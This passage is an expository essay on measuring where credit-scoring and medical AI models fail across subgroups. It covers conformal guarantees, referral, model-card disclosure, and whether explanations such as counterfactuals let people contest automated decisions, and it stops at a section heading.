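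Giving a reason also commits an official to applying it consistently. A loan officer who refuses a loan because of the applicant's debt ratio can expect a manager to ask why the next applicant, with the same ratio, got one. This pressure to be consistent is useful even if the officer is wrong about her own motives. A language model that judges each file separately is not held to its earlier reasons, as the two verdicts on one debt ratio show. The bank could apply the pressure itself by collecting the model's stated reasons and looking for approved applicants to whom the same reasons would apply.

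## Finding and stating the conditions under which a system fails

Explaining a score requires only the model, but warning loan officers about it requires finding out who repaid and counting the mistakes.

### Counting wrong refusals

Suppose the invented bank ran a trial in which it scored 13,000 applicants and lent to all of them regardless of score, and 10,000 repaid. The bank's rule would have refused 1,200 of those 10,000, or 12 percent. The bank then splits the results at four years of credit history. The refused applicant has three years, so she falls in the first column.

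| | Under four years of history | Four years or more | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Repaid, but the rule would refuse them | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Defaulted | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Defaulted, and the rule would refuse them | 700 | 1,600 | 2,300 |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 30% | 7.5% | 12% |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 46% | 27% | 34% |

The last row divides the wrong refusals by all refusals, which is 600 ÷ 1,300 for short histories and 600 ÷ 2,200 for the rest. From these counts the software firm could write any of three statements:

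> The program is right about 85 percent of applicants.

> The program refuses 30 percent of good borrowers with under four years of history, and 7.5 percent of other good borrowers.

> The program's refusals are wrong 46 percent of the time for applicants with under four years of history and 27 percent of the time for other applicants.

The overall accuracy figure combines 8,800 correct approvals and 2,300 correct refusals. A loan officer can do little with it except treat every application with slight caution.

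The error rates by group show which files to worry about, but they cover only applicants who would repay, and the officer doesn't know who those are. She wants to know how likely the refusal in front of her is to be a mistake. She could easily take 30 percent as the answer, but the figure for this applicant's group is 46 percent.

She needs to know what share of refusals are wrong. When that share is close to half, neither upholding nor reversing a refusal is safe, so she should ask for rent receipts before deciding. A 27 percent chance of error isn't small either, but if she has time to recheck only some files, she should start with those where the chance is close to half.

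Approving everyone with a short history, or only lowering the cutoff for them, would be a mistake. The rule would approve 1,700 people with short histories, and 300 of them, or 18 percent, would default, compared with 5 percent of the other people it approves. The score more often leads to both wrong approvals and wrong rejections in this group, which is a reason to look for better evidence.

The error rates by group are still the better figures for a regulator who wants to know how the program treats good borrowers. They also change less when the mix of applicants changes. If the number of applicants with short histories who would default fell by half, the rule would refuse 350 of them instead of 700. It would still refuse 30 percent of the good borrowers, but 600 of its 950 refusals, or 63 percent, would now be wrong.

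The gap between 30 and 7.5 percent doesn't prove that the firm built a bad or unfair model. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will usually perform unevenly across groups whose circumstances differ. If people with short histories are more often borderline cases, any model will make more mistakes about them. The researchers suggest reweighting the groups so that they have a similar mix of other characteristics, such as income, and checking how much of the gap remains. The firm needs that comparison to decide whether to rebuild the model, but the loan officer needs the warning whatever the result.

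### The outcomes nobody sees

Few banks would lend to every applicant just to collect data, so they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. According to *Hidden Tails* (2026), the American online lender LendingClub issued 53,367 loans in 2012, of which 8,644 ended in default, and rejected 337,277 applications. LendingClub therefore has no repayment record to compare with its decision for 86 percent of the applications.

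*Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) points out that testing a credit model only on approved borrowers also makes it look better than it is. A lender can try to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid from the records of approved borrowers who resemble them. This works if the lender rejected people purely on recorded data. But staff sometimes reject an applicant who has a court judgment for debt even though the scorecard would accept her. If that judgment isn't in the data, she looks the same as an approved borrower who has none.

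The invented bank's more basic problem is that it has almost no ordinary borrowers with low scores to learn from. It refuses everyone who scores under 400 unless a loan officer overrules the score, and officers presumably do so for applicants who look unusually safe.

The most dependable remedy is to approve a small random sample of the people the program would refuse. This is expensive, because at the rates in the table, lending to 100 such people with short histories would produce about 54 defaults. A firm that hasn't done this can still report how often approved borrowers default, by length of history, but it should say that its figure for wrong refusals is an estimate.

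### Groups too small to judge

A good average can hide a very bad result for a small group. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for the worst case:

lowest possible rate in the group = 1 − (1 − overall rate) ÷ group's share of the people tested

The bank's rule approves 88 percent of good borrowers and refuses the other 12 percent. People with short histories make up 20 percent of good borrowers, so the rule could approve as few as 1 − 0.12 ÷ 0.2 = 0.4, or 40 percent, of that group. Someone who knew only the overall refusal rate of 12 percent couldn't rule out that the bank refuses 60 percent of good borrowers with short histories. If a group made up only 5 percent of good borrowers, the bank could be refusing everyone in it.

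Breaking down the results closes this gap only if the group contains enough people. If the bank had tested the rule on 20 good borrowers with short histories and found that it refused six, the observed rate would be 30 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 15 to 52 percent. With 2,000 people and the same observed rate, the range would be 28 to 32 percent. Splitting the group further, for example by age, widens the range again.

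Medical researchers often have too few patients to compare how well a system works for different groups. Walston and colleagues calculate that if one patient in ten has tuberculosis, a test of an X-ray program needs about 1,400 patients of each sex to estimate the detection rate for each reasonably precisely. They suspect that 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined are too small. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) found that one heart-scan model seemed to work better for white patients than for Black or Asian patients, but the smaller groups had too few patients to tell whether the difference was real. A provider that can't tell whether a difference is real should report that it doesn't know, because readers may otherwise take "no significant difference" to mean that the groups fare equally well.

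Statisticians can make somewhat better estimates for small groups by also using cases with unknown outcomes. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) reports that on hospital data this reduced the error in estimates by race by a factor of 2.6, compared with using known outcomes alone. It is unclear how well this would work for a bank, whose cases with unknown outcomes are mostly people it refused.

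### Conditions nobody thought to test

The firm found the weakness with short histories because somebody thought to compare histories by length. *MCGrad*, a 2025 paper from Meta by Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, observes that practitioners often struggle to name the groups they should check.

Software can instead search for clusters of errors. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tried this on a model that looks for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They sorted about 22,000 test images into 15 clusters, using the model's outputs and internal numbers and those of a second, general-purpose image model. Then they compared accuracy across the clusters and across recorded groups, such as age, sex and race.

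| | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded groups | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Discovered clusters | 0.61 | 0.92 |

The disease is much more common in some clusters than in others, which explains some of the wider gap. But the share of enlarged hearts that the model caught also varied, from 10 to 98 percent, and how common the disease is can't explain that variation.

A cluster can become a warning only if someone describes it in words that a radiologist can use. One of the worst clusters contained many patients with pacemakers, which is easy to put in a manual. Two others had similar profiles in the recorded data, yet the model caught 39 percent of enlarged hearts in one and 15 percent in the other, and the researchers couldn't identify the reason. *HiBug2* (2025) also notes that the field has no standard way to evaluate searches for such clusters, so a provider can't know how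 many its search missed.

The search is also limited by the data available. In the town where an employer brought in workers from abroad, the bank's model uses only income, length of credit history and credit use. A newcomer who has repaid loans for twenty years in another country could have the same values for all three as a twenty-year-old with a first credit card. No search of those columns could separate them, although a loan officer might tell them apart in one conversation.

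### Another hospital, another year

A provider's own test results may not hold for its customers. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a program from the medical software company Epic that American hospitals use to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The researchers followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had first tuned the program to its own records.

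To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, one health system had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those thresholds, 13 to 26 percent of alerts were correct, depending on the site. A manual that gave a single threshold and a single share of correct alerts would mislead most of its readers. The better warning is to instruct each hospital to measure both figures itself, as Wong and colleagues recommend.

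A model's performance can also change over time within one place, and part of the change may be hard to notice. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* describes a model that forecasts which patients will be very thirsty after surgery. The model still ranked 152 later patients well by their risk of thirst, but its percentages were too high on average and too extreme. A nurse could still use it to decide whom to see first, but would be misled by taking a forecast of "90 percent" literally.

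### Attaching the warning to one applicant

A confidence score works as a warning about one applicant only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur.

Like accuracy, calibration can hold on average and fail within a group. Suppose the bank's program prints "66 percent likely to default" beside every refusal. Of the 3,500 people it would refuse, 2,300, or 66 percent, would default, so the statement passes the usual check. But the true figure is 54 percent among those with short histories and 73 percent among the others. The program overstates the risk for the first group and understates it for the second, and the errors cancel out in the average.

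In response, researchers also check calibration within groups, though usually only groups chosen in advance. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a test that checks for miscalibration in every subgroup that appears in the data, but it can't check groups that the data don't distinguish.

A program could also flag inputs unlike anything in its training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual methods don't do this. Some measure whether the model is uncertain about its answer, and others whether the input produces unusual numbers inside the model. A model trained to tell cats from dogs can be confident that an aeroplane is one of them if the plane shares the features the model uses to separate the two. The researchers also trained an image model on aeroplanes,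 cats and trucks, so it never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. When they then showed it dogs, one popular method was barely better than chance at recognising them as new.

A check for unfamiliar inputs might catch an applicant with an income of ten million, but it would miss a newcomer from abroad with three years of credit history, because three years is an ordinary value.

### Prediction sets and the guarantee behind them

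*Conformal prediction* is a way of adding a guarantee to almost any model. The program gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and makes the set large enough to contain the right answer at a promised rate. For a 90 percent guarantee, the bank could proceed like this:

1. Take 99 past borrowers whom the firm did not use to fit the model, and have the model estimate each one's chance of repaying.
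2. Give each borrower an error, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what the borrower in fact did.
3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new applicant, include every outcome whose error would be at most 0.7, which means every outcome with a probability of at least 30 percent.

If the model gives an applicant an 85 percent chance of repaying, the set contains only "repay". At 60 percent, it contains both "repay" and "default", and the officer can see that the prediction is uncertain. The 90th place comes from multiplying the desired rate by the number of borrowers plus one (0.9 × 100 = 90).

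The guarantee requires each new applicant to be like the 99 borrowers, as if the bank had drawn all 100 people at random from the same population. A bank that knows the outcomes only for people it approved can't claim the guarantee for people it would refuse.

Even when that condition holds, the promise applies to the average across all applicants. If a fifth of applicants have short histories, and sets are right for 70 percent of them and 95 percent of everyone else, the average is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 percent. The bank has kept its promise, even though sets fail six times as often for people with short histories.

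In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts of Alzheimer's disease that give ranges for future test results. They ran 68 checks on the highest-risk group for traits such as genetic risk, age and severity. In 57 of them, a standard method met its target on average but fell short for that group.

They found two causes. In some groups the errors have more extreme values than in the whole population, so a range set for the whole population is too narrow for them, however much data the researchers collect. Calibrating each group separately would address this, but small groups then have too little data. If a group has nine past patients, the largest of their nine errors sets the widest range the method can support. A tenth patient has a one-in-ten chance of having the largest error of the ten, so the method can promise only 90 percent coverage.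 Promising 95 percent requires at least 19 past patients in the group.

Both problems affected patients in the worst range of a dementia scale. The target was 95 percent coverage, but the general method covered 87.5 percent of these patients' visits and separate calibration covered 72.5 percent. Zhong and colleagues reached the target by combining separate calibration with borrowed data and a minimum width. Their ranges were about 1.6 times as wide as the standard ones.

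The shortfall was concentrated in groups defined by illness and genetic risk. Groups defined by sex, age, education and race met the target on average, although people aged 80 and over did not. An auditor who checked only averages for the usual demographic traits would have found little wrong. A bank could miss the weakness with short histories in the same way.

*Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) cites proofs that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the promised rate for every possible kind of person. Providers therefore have to choose groups, but *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that real groups overlap, which the simplest group-by-group method can't handle. Finer groups also tend to produce larger sets, according to *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026). Larger sets are less useful, since a program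 that answered "repay or default" for every loan applicant would never be wrong but wouldn't help the bank decide whom to lend to.

### Referring cases to a person

A warning attached to a case can trigger a *referral*, where the program leaves the decision to a person. How well this works depends on the rule for choosing cases. If the bank referred only applicants who score within 30 points of the cutoff, it would miss the refused applicant, whose score is unreliable but 50 points short.

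Suppose it instead referred every refusal of someone with under four years of history. Loan officers would review 1,300 files instead of 3,500, and those files would contain half of all the wrong refusals. About one in two of the files they reviewed would be a wrong refusal, compared with one in nearly four among the other refusals. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of a review and on how often officers make mistakes themselves. Approving 400 good borrowers who had been refused does the bank little good if the officer also approves 300 who default. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) includes both review cost and officer error when calculating whether to refer a case.

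Referral can harm the group it is meant to help. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that models tend to be less certain about people who are scarce in their data, so referral disproportionately sends these people to unaided human judgement and can widen gaps in accuracy between groups. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) adds that reviewers get a skewed sample of cases. The loan officers in the example would mainly review people with short histories whom the program had refused, and might come to think such people are usually bad risks, although two-thirds of applicants with short histories would repay.

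### Reports after release

Some failures become known only when someone reports them. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), this should help detect risks early.

American experience with medical devices is discouraging. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports of problems between 2010 and 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98 percent of the reports. Those devices may not have been the most dangerous, because nobody knows how often people used each one, and their makers may have been more diligent about reporting. None of the reports recorded where the event happened. The form was also designed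 for malfunctions, which in the usual sense don't include a program that works as built but does badly for one group of patients.

Wrongly refused loans are even less likely to show up in incident databases. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a harm reaches a public database only if someone notices it, attributes it to AI, records it and reports it. Its example of a harm that would probably never get there is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. Each person sees only their own refusal and can't tell that it is part of a pattern. Incident reports are good at revealing dramatic failures that nobody predicted, but a lack of reports is weak evidence that a scoring program works.

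### What providers write down

Model cards are the usual place to publish such findings. The original template, which *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reproduces, has space for warnings about out-of-scope uses and about "factors" that might affect performance, including groups of people, environmental conditions and technical attributes. The firm could list length of credit history as a factor, with both rows of percentages from the table, and reuse the entry in the instructions for use that Article 13 will require.

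Most model cards contain much less. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Over 90 percent described the model's architecture. About 60 percent covered bias and fairness, though often superficially. Many had a section on limitations, but it gave little detail.

Larger counts give lower figures. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found technical limitations for 16.7 percent of about 98,000 models on the site, and a safety risk assessment for 9.8 percent. It also found no stated intended use for any model, which is hard to believe, so its method probably missed a lot of ordinary text. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a separate analysis of 159,000 models in which 18 percent reported information on bias. *ES-Trace* (2026) warns that audits of cards alone can miss disclosures in the documents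 they link to. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but it seems safe to say that most shared models come without a useful warning. This matters less for the many that are hobby projects.

The biggest companies aren't clearly becoming more transparent. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave developers of large general-purpose models an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, but the criteria changed between the two editions, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The companies tended to publish risk evaluations but gave few details of how they had carried them out.

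Results for different patient groups are often missing even in medicine, where regulators review AI products and researchers publish trials of them. Walston and colleagues found 545 studies of commercial radiology programs. Only 77 gave both the number of patients and the program's performance for groups defined by age, sex or race, and more recent studies were not significantly more likely to include results by group. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 4.5 percent of the summaries of AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration described the demographic makeup of the people in the tests.

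*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that no product approved in Japan reported results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three reported how performance varied with the make of scanner. One program detected 65 percent of lung nodules on GE scanners and 69 percent on Canon scanners. The difference is small, but a radiologist knows which scanner she is using, so she can tell which figure applies.

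## Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

A refused applicant with a short credit history can learn from a warning that 46 percent of refusals in her group are wrong, but not whether hers is one of them. The Court of Justice expected an explanation to help with this, since it gave CK a right to one largely so that she could contest the decision. Most explanation methods are poor at showing whether a decision was wrong, although a good refusal letter can contain other information that helps.

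### Three purposes of an explanation

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) separate three purposes that explanations might serve: justification, recourse and contestation. Justification is about whether an organisation should use a system. Experts test the system on many cases, and its developers and the organisation have to show that it is reliable. Recourse and contestation both concern a single person. Huang and Grote count asking for a review or a rerun as contestation, as well as demanding that the organisation revoke the decision. The person contesting a decision has to find the mistake herself.

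The explanation "You would have received the loan if you had used 45 percent of your credit limit" helps a rejected applicant with recourse, but it gives her no grounds for complaint if she really does use 70 percent. "You would have received the loan if you had been a man" would give her a strong start to a complaint, but no useful advice. Huang and Grote point out that the two purposes call for almost entirely different inputs, because advice has to concern things she can change and discrimination mostly concerns things she can't. A bank therefore can't expect one counterfactual to serve both purposes.

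The usual case for explanation methods as an aid to contestation goes like this:

1. People may contest automated decisions about them.
2. Contesting a decision takes reasons.
3. Explanation methods supply reasons.
4. Therefore explanation methods enable people to contest decisions.

In Europe, the GDPR establishes the first premise for decisions that software makes alone. The second is hard to deny, since an applicant who writes only "I disagree" gives a reviewer nothing to assess. But "reasons" means different things in the second and third premises. To contest the refusal, the applicant needs reasons to think it was wrong, while feature contributions and counterfactuals describe why the model produced it. Her heavy credit use explains why the formula refused her, but it gives her no reason to think the formula should have approved her.

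Defenders of the argument can reply that she has knowledge of her own. The legal scholars Selbst and Barocas argued in 2018 that people should compare an explanation with their intuitions. If an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan improved someone's chances, anyone can see that something is wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examined what a person can conclude when an explanation conflicts with their intuitions.

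### Four levels of error

They begin by defining a wrong decision in terms of the lender's own aims. Let *y* be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not, let p(x) be the share of people with data *x* who would repay, and let τ be the chance of repayment that the bank insists on. Three decisions can then come apart:

- the decision that is right in fact: lend if y = 1
- the decision that is right on the data: lend if p(x) > τ
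- the decision the bank makes: lend if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here p̂ is the model's estimate of p, and x̃ is the data in the bank's file, which may contain mistakes.

Suppose the invented bank requires a chance of repayment above 60 percent, and 46 percent of people with exactly the applicant's figures would repay. The refusal is correct given the data, but still turns out wrong if she is one of those who would repay. A high rate of wrong refusals therefore doesn't prove that a bank has departed from its own standard. It may only mean that three figures are too little information to predict reliably who will repay.

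Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels at which someone might find fault:

| Level | What is wrong | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not fit the truth about the person | The bank refused her, but she would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not the one her true data support | The bank refused her, but most people with her figures repay, enough to pass the 60 percent mark |
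| Somewhere contestability | Some decision about similar data is not the one those data support | The bank wrongly approved or refused someone whose figures are close to hers |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | Some estimate for similar data is off, perhaps without affecting any decision | The model gives a similar person a 40 percent chance instead of 50, and refusal is right either way |

Only the top two levels give the bank a reason to reverse this refusal. Nearly every model makes errors somewhere, so finding an error in a case similar to the applicant's shows very little about her own.

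### Why a strange explanation proves so little

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree of unlimited depth on old German loan records. It refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 Deutschmarks. The nearest counterfactual was the same person asking for 1,382, which the tree would have approved. A difference of 38 marks should hardly matter, and asking for more should not help an applicant. The case is extreme, because the researchers found it by searching all the refused applicants for the closest counterfactual, but it is the kind of explanation that ought to make a complaint easy.

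If two nearly identical applications deserve the same decision, the tree got one of them wrong, but the counterfactual doesn't show which. Perhaps the tree should have approved the applicant at 1,344, or perhaps it should also have refused the loan at 1,382, in which case the real decision was correct.

An invented example shows that both can happen. Suppose a bank knows one number about each person, x, which is between 0 and 1 and equals the person's true chance of repaying. The bank wants to approve everyone whose chance of repaying is at least 0.5. But its model estimates that chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise, so it approves people whose x is between 0.25 and 0.75.

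An applicant at 0.2 is refused a loan and learns that a tiny improvement, to 0.26, would have brought approval. She objects that such a small step can't matter. She is right, but the bank should refuse at both points, so the mistake is the approval at 0.26 and her own refusal is correct. An applicant at 0.8 who is wrongly refused could make the same objection, because 0.74 would have been approved.

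Feature contributions support even weaker conclusions, because they can reveal a bad estimate where no nearby decision is wrong. Near 0.6, LIME would correctly show that a higher number lowers the model's estimate, although a higher number should raise it. At 0.6, the model estimates 0.8 when the truth is 0.6. Yet the bank is right to approve the person at 0.6, and it also decides correctly for everyone within 0.1 of her.

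This assumes the reader's intuition is correct, and intuitions often aren't. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of two applicants who differ only in age, one 17 and the other 18. The small difference matters because a 17-year-old can't legally sign the contract. A very high income can also go with irregular self-employment, so more income doesn't necessarily mean less risk.

Their examples omit an exception. An applicant may have a rule that settles her case, such as "anyone who has repaid loans without fail for twenty years will repay this one." If that rule is correct and she meets its condition, the refusal was wrong. But she can conclude this from the rule and the refusal alone, so explaining how the model works adds nothing.

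The deep tree was right about 68 percent of the applicants in its test. Since 70 percent of the people in the records were good borrowers, a bank that approved everybody would have been right slightly more often. That is a strong reason for the lender to stop using the tree, but it concerns justification and doesn't show that the person who asked for 1,344 marks would have repaid them.

How much this matters depends on what a complaint has to achieve. Huang and Grote distinguish information that is enough to trigger a review from information that is enough to overturn the decision. They ask only for the first, which has to show a serious possibility of error. A counterfactual as odd as the 38 marks surely meets that standard. Freiesleben and colleagues mostly have reversal in mind, but they accept that a nearby error can be a starting point, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions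 suggest. The standard argument fails if "contest" means getting the decision overturned, but it can survive if "contest" means getting a human to look again.

### Three kinds of evidence that bear on the case

Freiesleben and colleagues then look for evidence that should persuade a bank by its own standards, and they find three kinds.

One is disagreement between equally good models. Whoever trains a model makes many choices, some arbitrary, such as the random numbers that training starts from. Different choices produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the firm trains 100 models in the same way, and 60 would refuse the applicant while 40 would approve her. If her data support approval, 60 of the models are wrong about her, and if they support refusal, 40 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40 percent chance of being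 wrong about her. In general, the chance is at least the smaller of the two shares. The researchers recommend telling the person this figure, calculated from models drawn at random and without regard to her data.

This information is valuable, but it doesn't seem to warrant reversing the refusal. The bound describes how the bank picks its models and would still be 40 percent if the bank had happened to pick one that approved her, so the disagreement undermines an approval as much as a refusal. The sensible response is to gather more facts about her, especially if the models disagree only because all their estimates are close to the cutoff.

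The models can also agree on a wrong decision. If the firm fits all 100 models to records that leave out loans from abroad, they may all refuse a newcomer who has repaid such loans for twenty years. The theorem then gives a lower bound of zero, which is correct but doesn't help her.

Wrong data make a much simpler case. Suppose the 70 percent belongs to somebody else's account and the applicant really uses 45 percent. With the correct figure she scores 400, and the bank's own rule approves her. The bank could object only by arguing that its rule is unreliable, which would be an odd defence of a decision based on that rule. To make this case, she has to see the data in her file and be able to check what score the model gives with the corrected figure, which the researchers call "what-if" access. With the three-term formula, she can calculate that score by hand.

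The remaining kind is a fact that the model never considered. The bank's formula leaves out rent receipts and repayment records from other countries, for example. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the old philosophical principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. They also prove that adding facts never makes the best possible decisions wrong more often, on average. Pointing to such a fact is the closest an applicant can get to showing that a refusal is wrong in fact, because nobody can observe whether she would have repaid. It can still fail, because someone with every sign against them may win the lottery and repay, which no evidence available when the bank decided would have predicted.

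In practice, applicants have to negotiate over overlooked facts. The bank has no model that converts rent receipts into points, so the applicant has to argue for how much they should count, and the loan officer has to judge. The researchers think officers should be most willing to listen where the model performs poorly or is very uncertain, and officers can identify those files from a warning about short credit histories.

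Explanations can still help show that a decision was wrong. The letter that the invented bank would write under the GDPR lists the data it used, so the applicant can spot that the 70 percent figure is wrong. It also shows that the bank considered only three things, which could prompt her to mention a fourth. Both uses depend on the list of inputs. The contribution of −60 points for credit use wouldn't reveal the error, because it would be the same whether or not the figure behind it was hers.

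Freiesleben and colleagues argue that Europeans may already have rights to all of this. The GDPR lets people express their point of view, which could include submitting new facts, and an explanation could include what-if access and the rate of disagreement between models. The Court of Justice did not go that far in CK's case. The researchers concede that training many models and answering every submission would cost a bank money, but suggest that a decision nobody can effectively contest shouldn't be automatic.

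### Letting the applicant ask the questions

Huang and Grote sort the mistakes themselves into kinds, and find that counterfactuals help with some more than others.

A model may treat someone differently because of a trait it should ignore. A counterfactual that changes that trait can be powerful evidence of this, even if a smaller change would also have altered the result. Suppose a job applicant would have succeeded with one more year's experience, and would also have succeeded if he were white. He should be free to rely on the second counterfactual, even if a computer rates it as the bigger change.

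A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about an unusual person. In an invented example, a hospital's program predicts that a vegan called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that his diet made the difference. The pattern is sensible, because vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual helps him see that the usual reasoning doesn't fit his case, but only if he can connect what he knows about diet, iron, anaemia and his own condition, which few patients would do.

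Counterfactuals are poorly suited to catching simple data errors. Suppose a bank turns down Aisha's mortgage application because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She would notice the error if the bank happened to send her a counterfactual about that ratio, but it might send one about something else. Asking her to check her file would be easier.

Huang and Grote therefore propose letting the affected person choose the questions and ask several. The refused applicant could enter 45 percent for her credit use, then eight years for her credit history, and see the result each time. She would no longer depend on the bank to guess which counterfactual she needs.

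The number of questions would have to be limited, because answers can reveal other people's data or the model itself. But a few questions may not be enough for a thorough search, which has to test combinations of traits. A model might treat women the same as men and Black applicants the same as white applicants, but still treat Black women worse than white men. There are seven possible changes to test for three traits with two values each, and 1,023 for ten such traits.

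Many people wouldn't know what to ask. Huang and Grote suggest case workers who know the system and earlier complaints and can pick out the relevant facts, as a doctor does by asking a patient with headaches the right questions. They leave open how much of this help is affordable. It would be excessive for a phone contract at ten euros a month, but much easier to justify for a mortgage.

### Bias that no explanation names

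Explanations sometimes expose bias. The Finnish borrower learned from his lender that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman. He could learn this because the lender's system used his sex directly and the lender disclosed that it did.

Two applicants to the invented bank both earn 40 thousand, have three years of credit history and use 70 percent of their limit. One grew up in the bank's country and got her first credit card at 21. The other moved there three years ago, after repaying loans elsewhere for twenty years. Both score 350 and get the same letter, which names credit use as the main reason. The letter is faithful in both cases. It doesn't mention national origin, because the formula has no term for it.

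The trial in which the bank lent to everyone would tell a different story if its records included where people came from. Suppose the 1,300 refusals of people with short histories divide like this:

| | Newcomers | Others | All with short histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 500 | 800 | 1,300 |
| Would have repaid | 350 | 250 | 600 |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 70% | 31% | 46% |

The bank is wrong about newcomers more than twice as often, and no explanation of a single refusal could reveal this. Changing the newcomer's origin in a what-if query would leave her score at 350, because the formula doesn't use origin. Even after a hundred such queries, origin would seem to make no difference. The formula does treat the two applicants identically, but the harm arises because the same three figures mean different things for each of them.

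Conversely, Huang and Grote note that a model may perform equally well for every group and still have turned down one person because of her race. Figures about groups might not show that, but the right counterfactual could. Someone who wants to rule out bias therefore needs both kinds of check.

The real case of Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, falls in between. In 2012 and 2013 he applied for a series of low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified. Every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A counterfactual might have shown that a better test result would have got him an interview, but it would not have mentioned his illness. To base a complaint on it, someone had to suspect that the illness had lowered the result and know that it hadn't affected his work. Behm learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest band. His father, a retired lawyer,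 recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint.

These examples all assume honest explanations, and an organisation can also make the explanation of a biased decision look innocent.

### The case for a right to explanation

If explanations are this weak as proof, why should anybody be owed one? The best-known philosophical answer, from Vredenburgh's *The right to explanation* (2022), is that people have an interest in *informed self-advocacy*. This interest covers having a say in the rules that govern them, being able to plan their lives around those rules, and holding someone to account when a decision is mistaken or unfair. It is especially strong in institutions that people can't easily avoid and in which others have power over them, such as courts, employers and lenders.

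Vredenburgh begins with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who cannot defend himself because he never learns the charge or the rules. Schoolteachers in Washington, D.C. faced a milder version of this problem from 2009, when the city began using a secret and complicated model to help decide which teachers to dismiss. Nobody could explain to them why their colleagues had lost their jobs.

Kyle Behm's case shows why evidence of a mistake, such as an auditor's figures, is not enough. Behm had some evidence, his "red" result, and it led to a complaint because his father happened to be a lawyer. Most people in his position would not have seen its significance. *The Right to Explanation* concludes that people need to know the rule and why the institution considers it appropriate, so that they can judge whether those reasons hold in their own case.

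Vredenburgh asks for less than CK received, requiring a general description of the rules, with free help from experts, but not a record of how one output came about. A government program in Australia shows how much a general description can achieve. To find people who had claimed too much in benefits, it spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights. Suppose someone earns 26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claims benefits. The program treats her as earning 1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, and so accuses her of hiding income in the thirteen fortnights when she had none. Once she knows the rule, she can see why it is wrong about her.

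That is the strongest kind of example for the right, and the objection about nearby errors doesn't apply to it. She knows her income in each fortnight, so she can check the program's claim directly. The loan applicant can't check a claim about whether she will repay, because it is about the future.

The proposal is less convincing for very complicated models. Vredenburgh would let an institution explain them through simpler rules that mostly give the same results. This is less burdensome, but the rules may not match the model in the case a person is disputing. The Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", which is a better standard for showing that a decision was wrong.

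### The case that accuracy is enough

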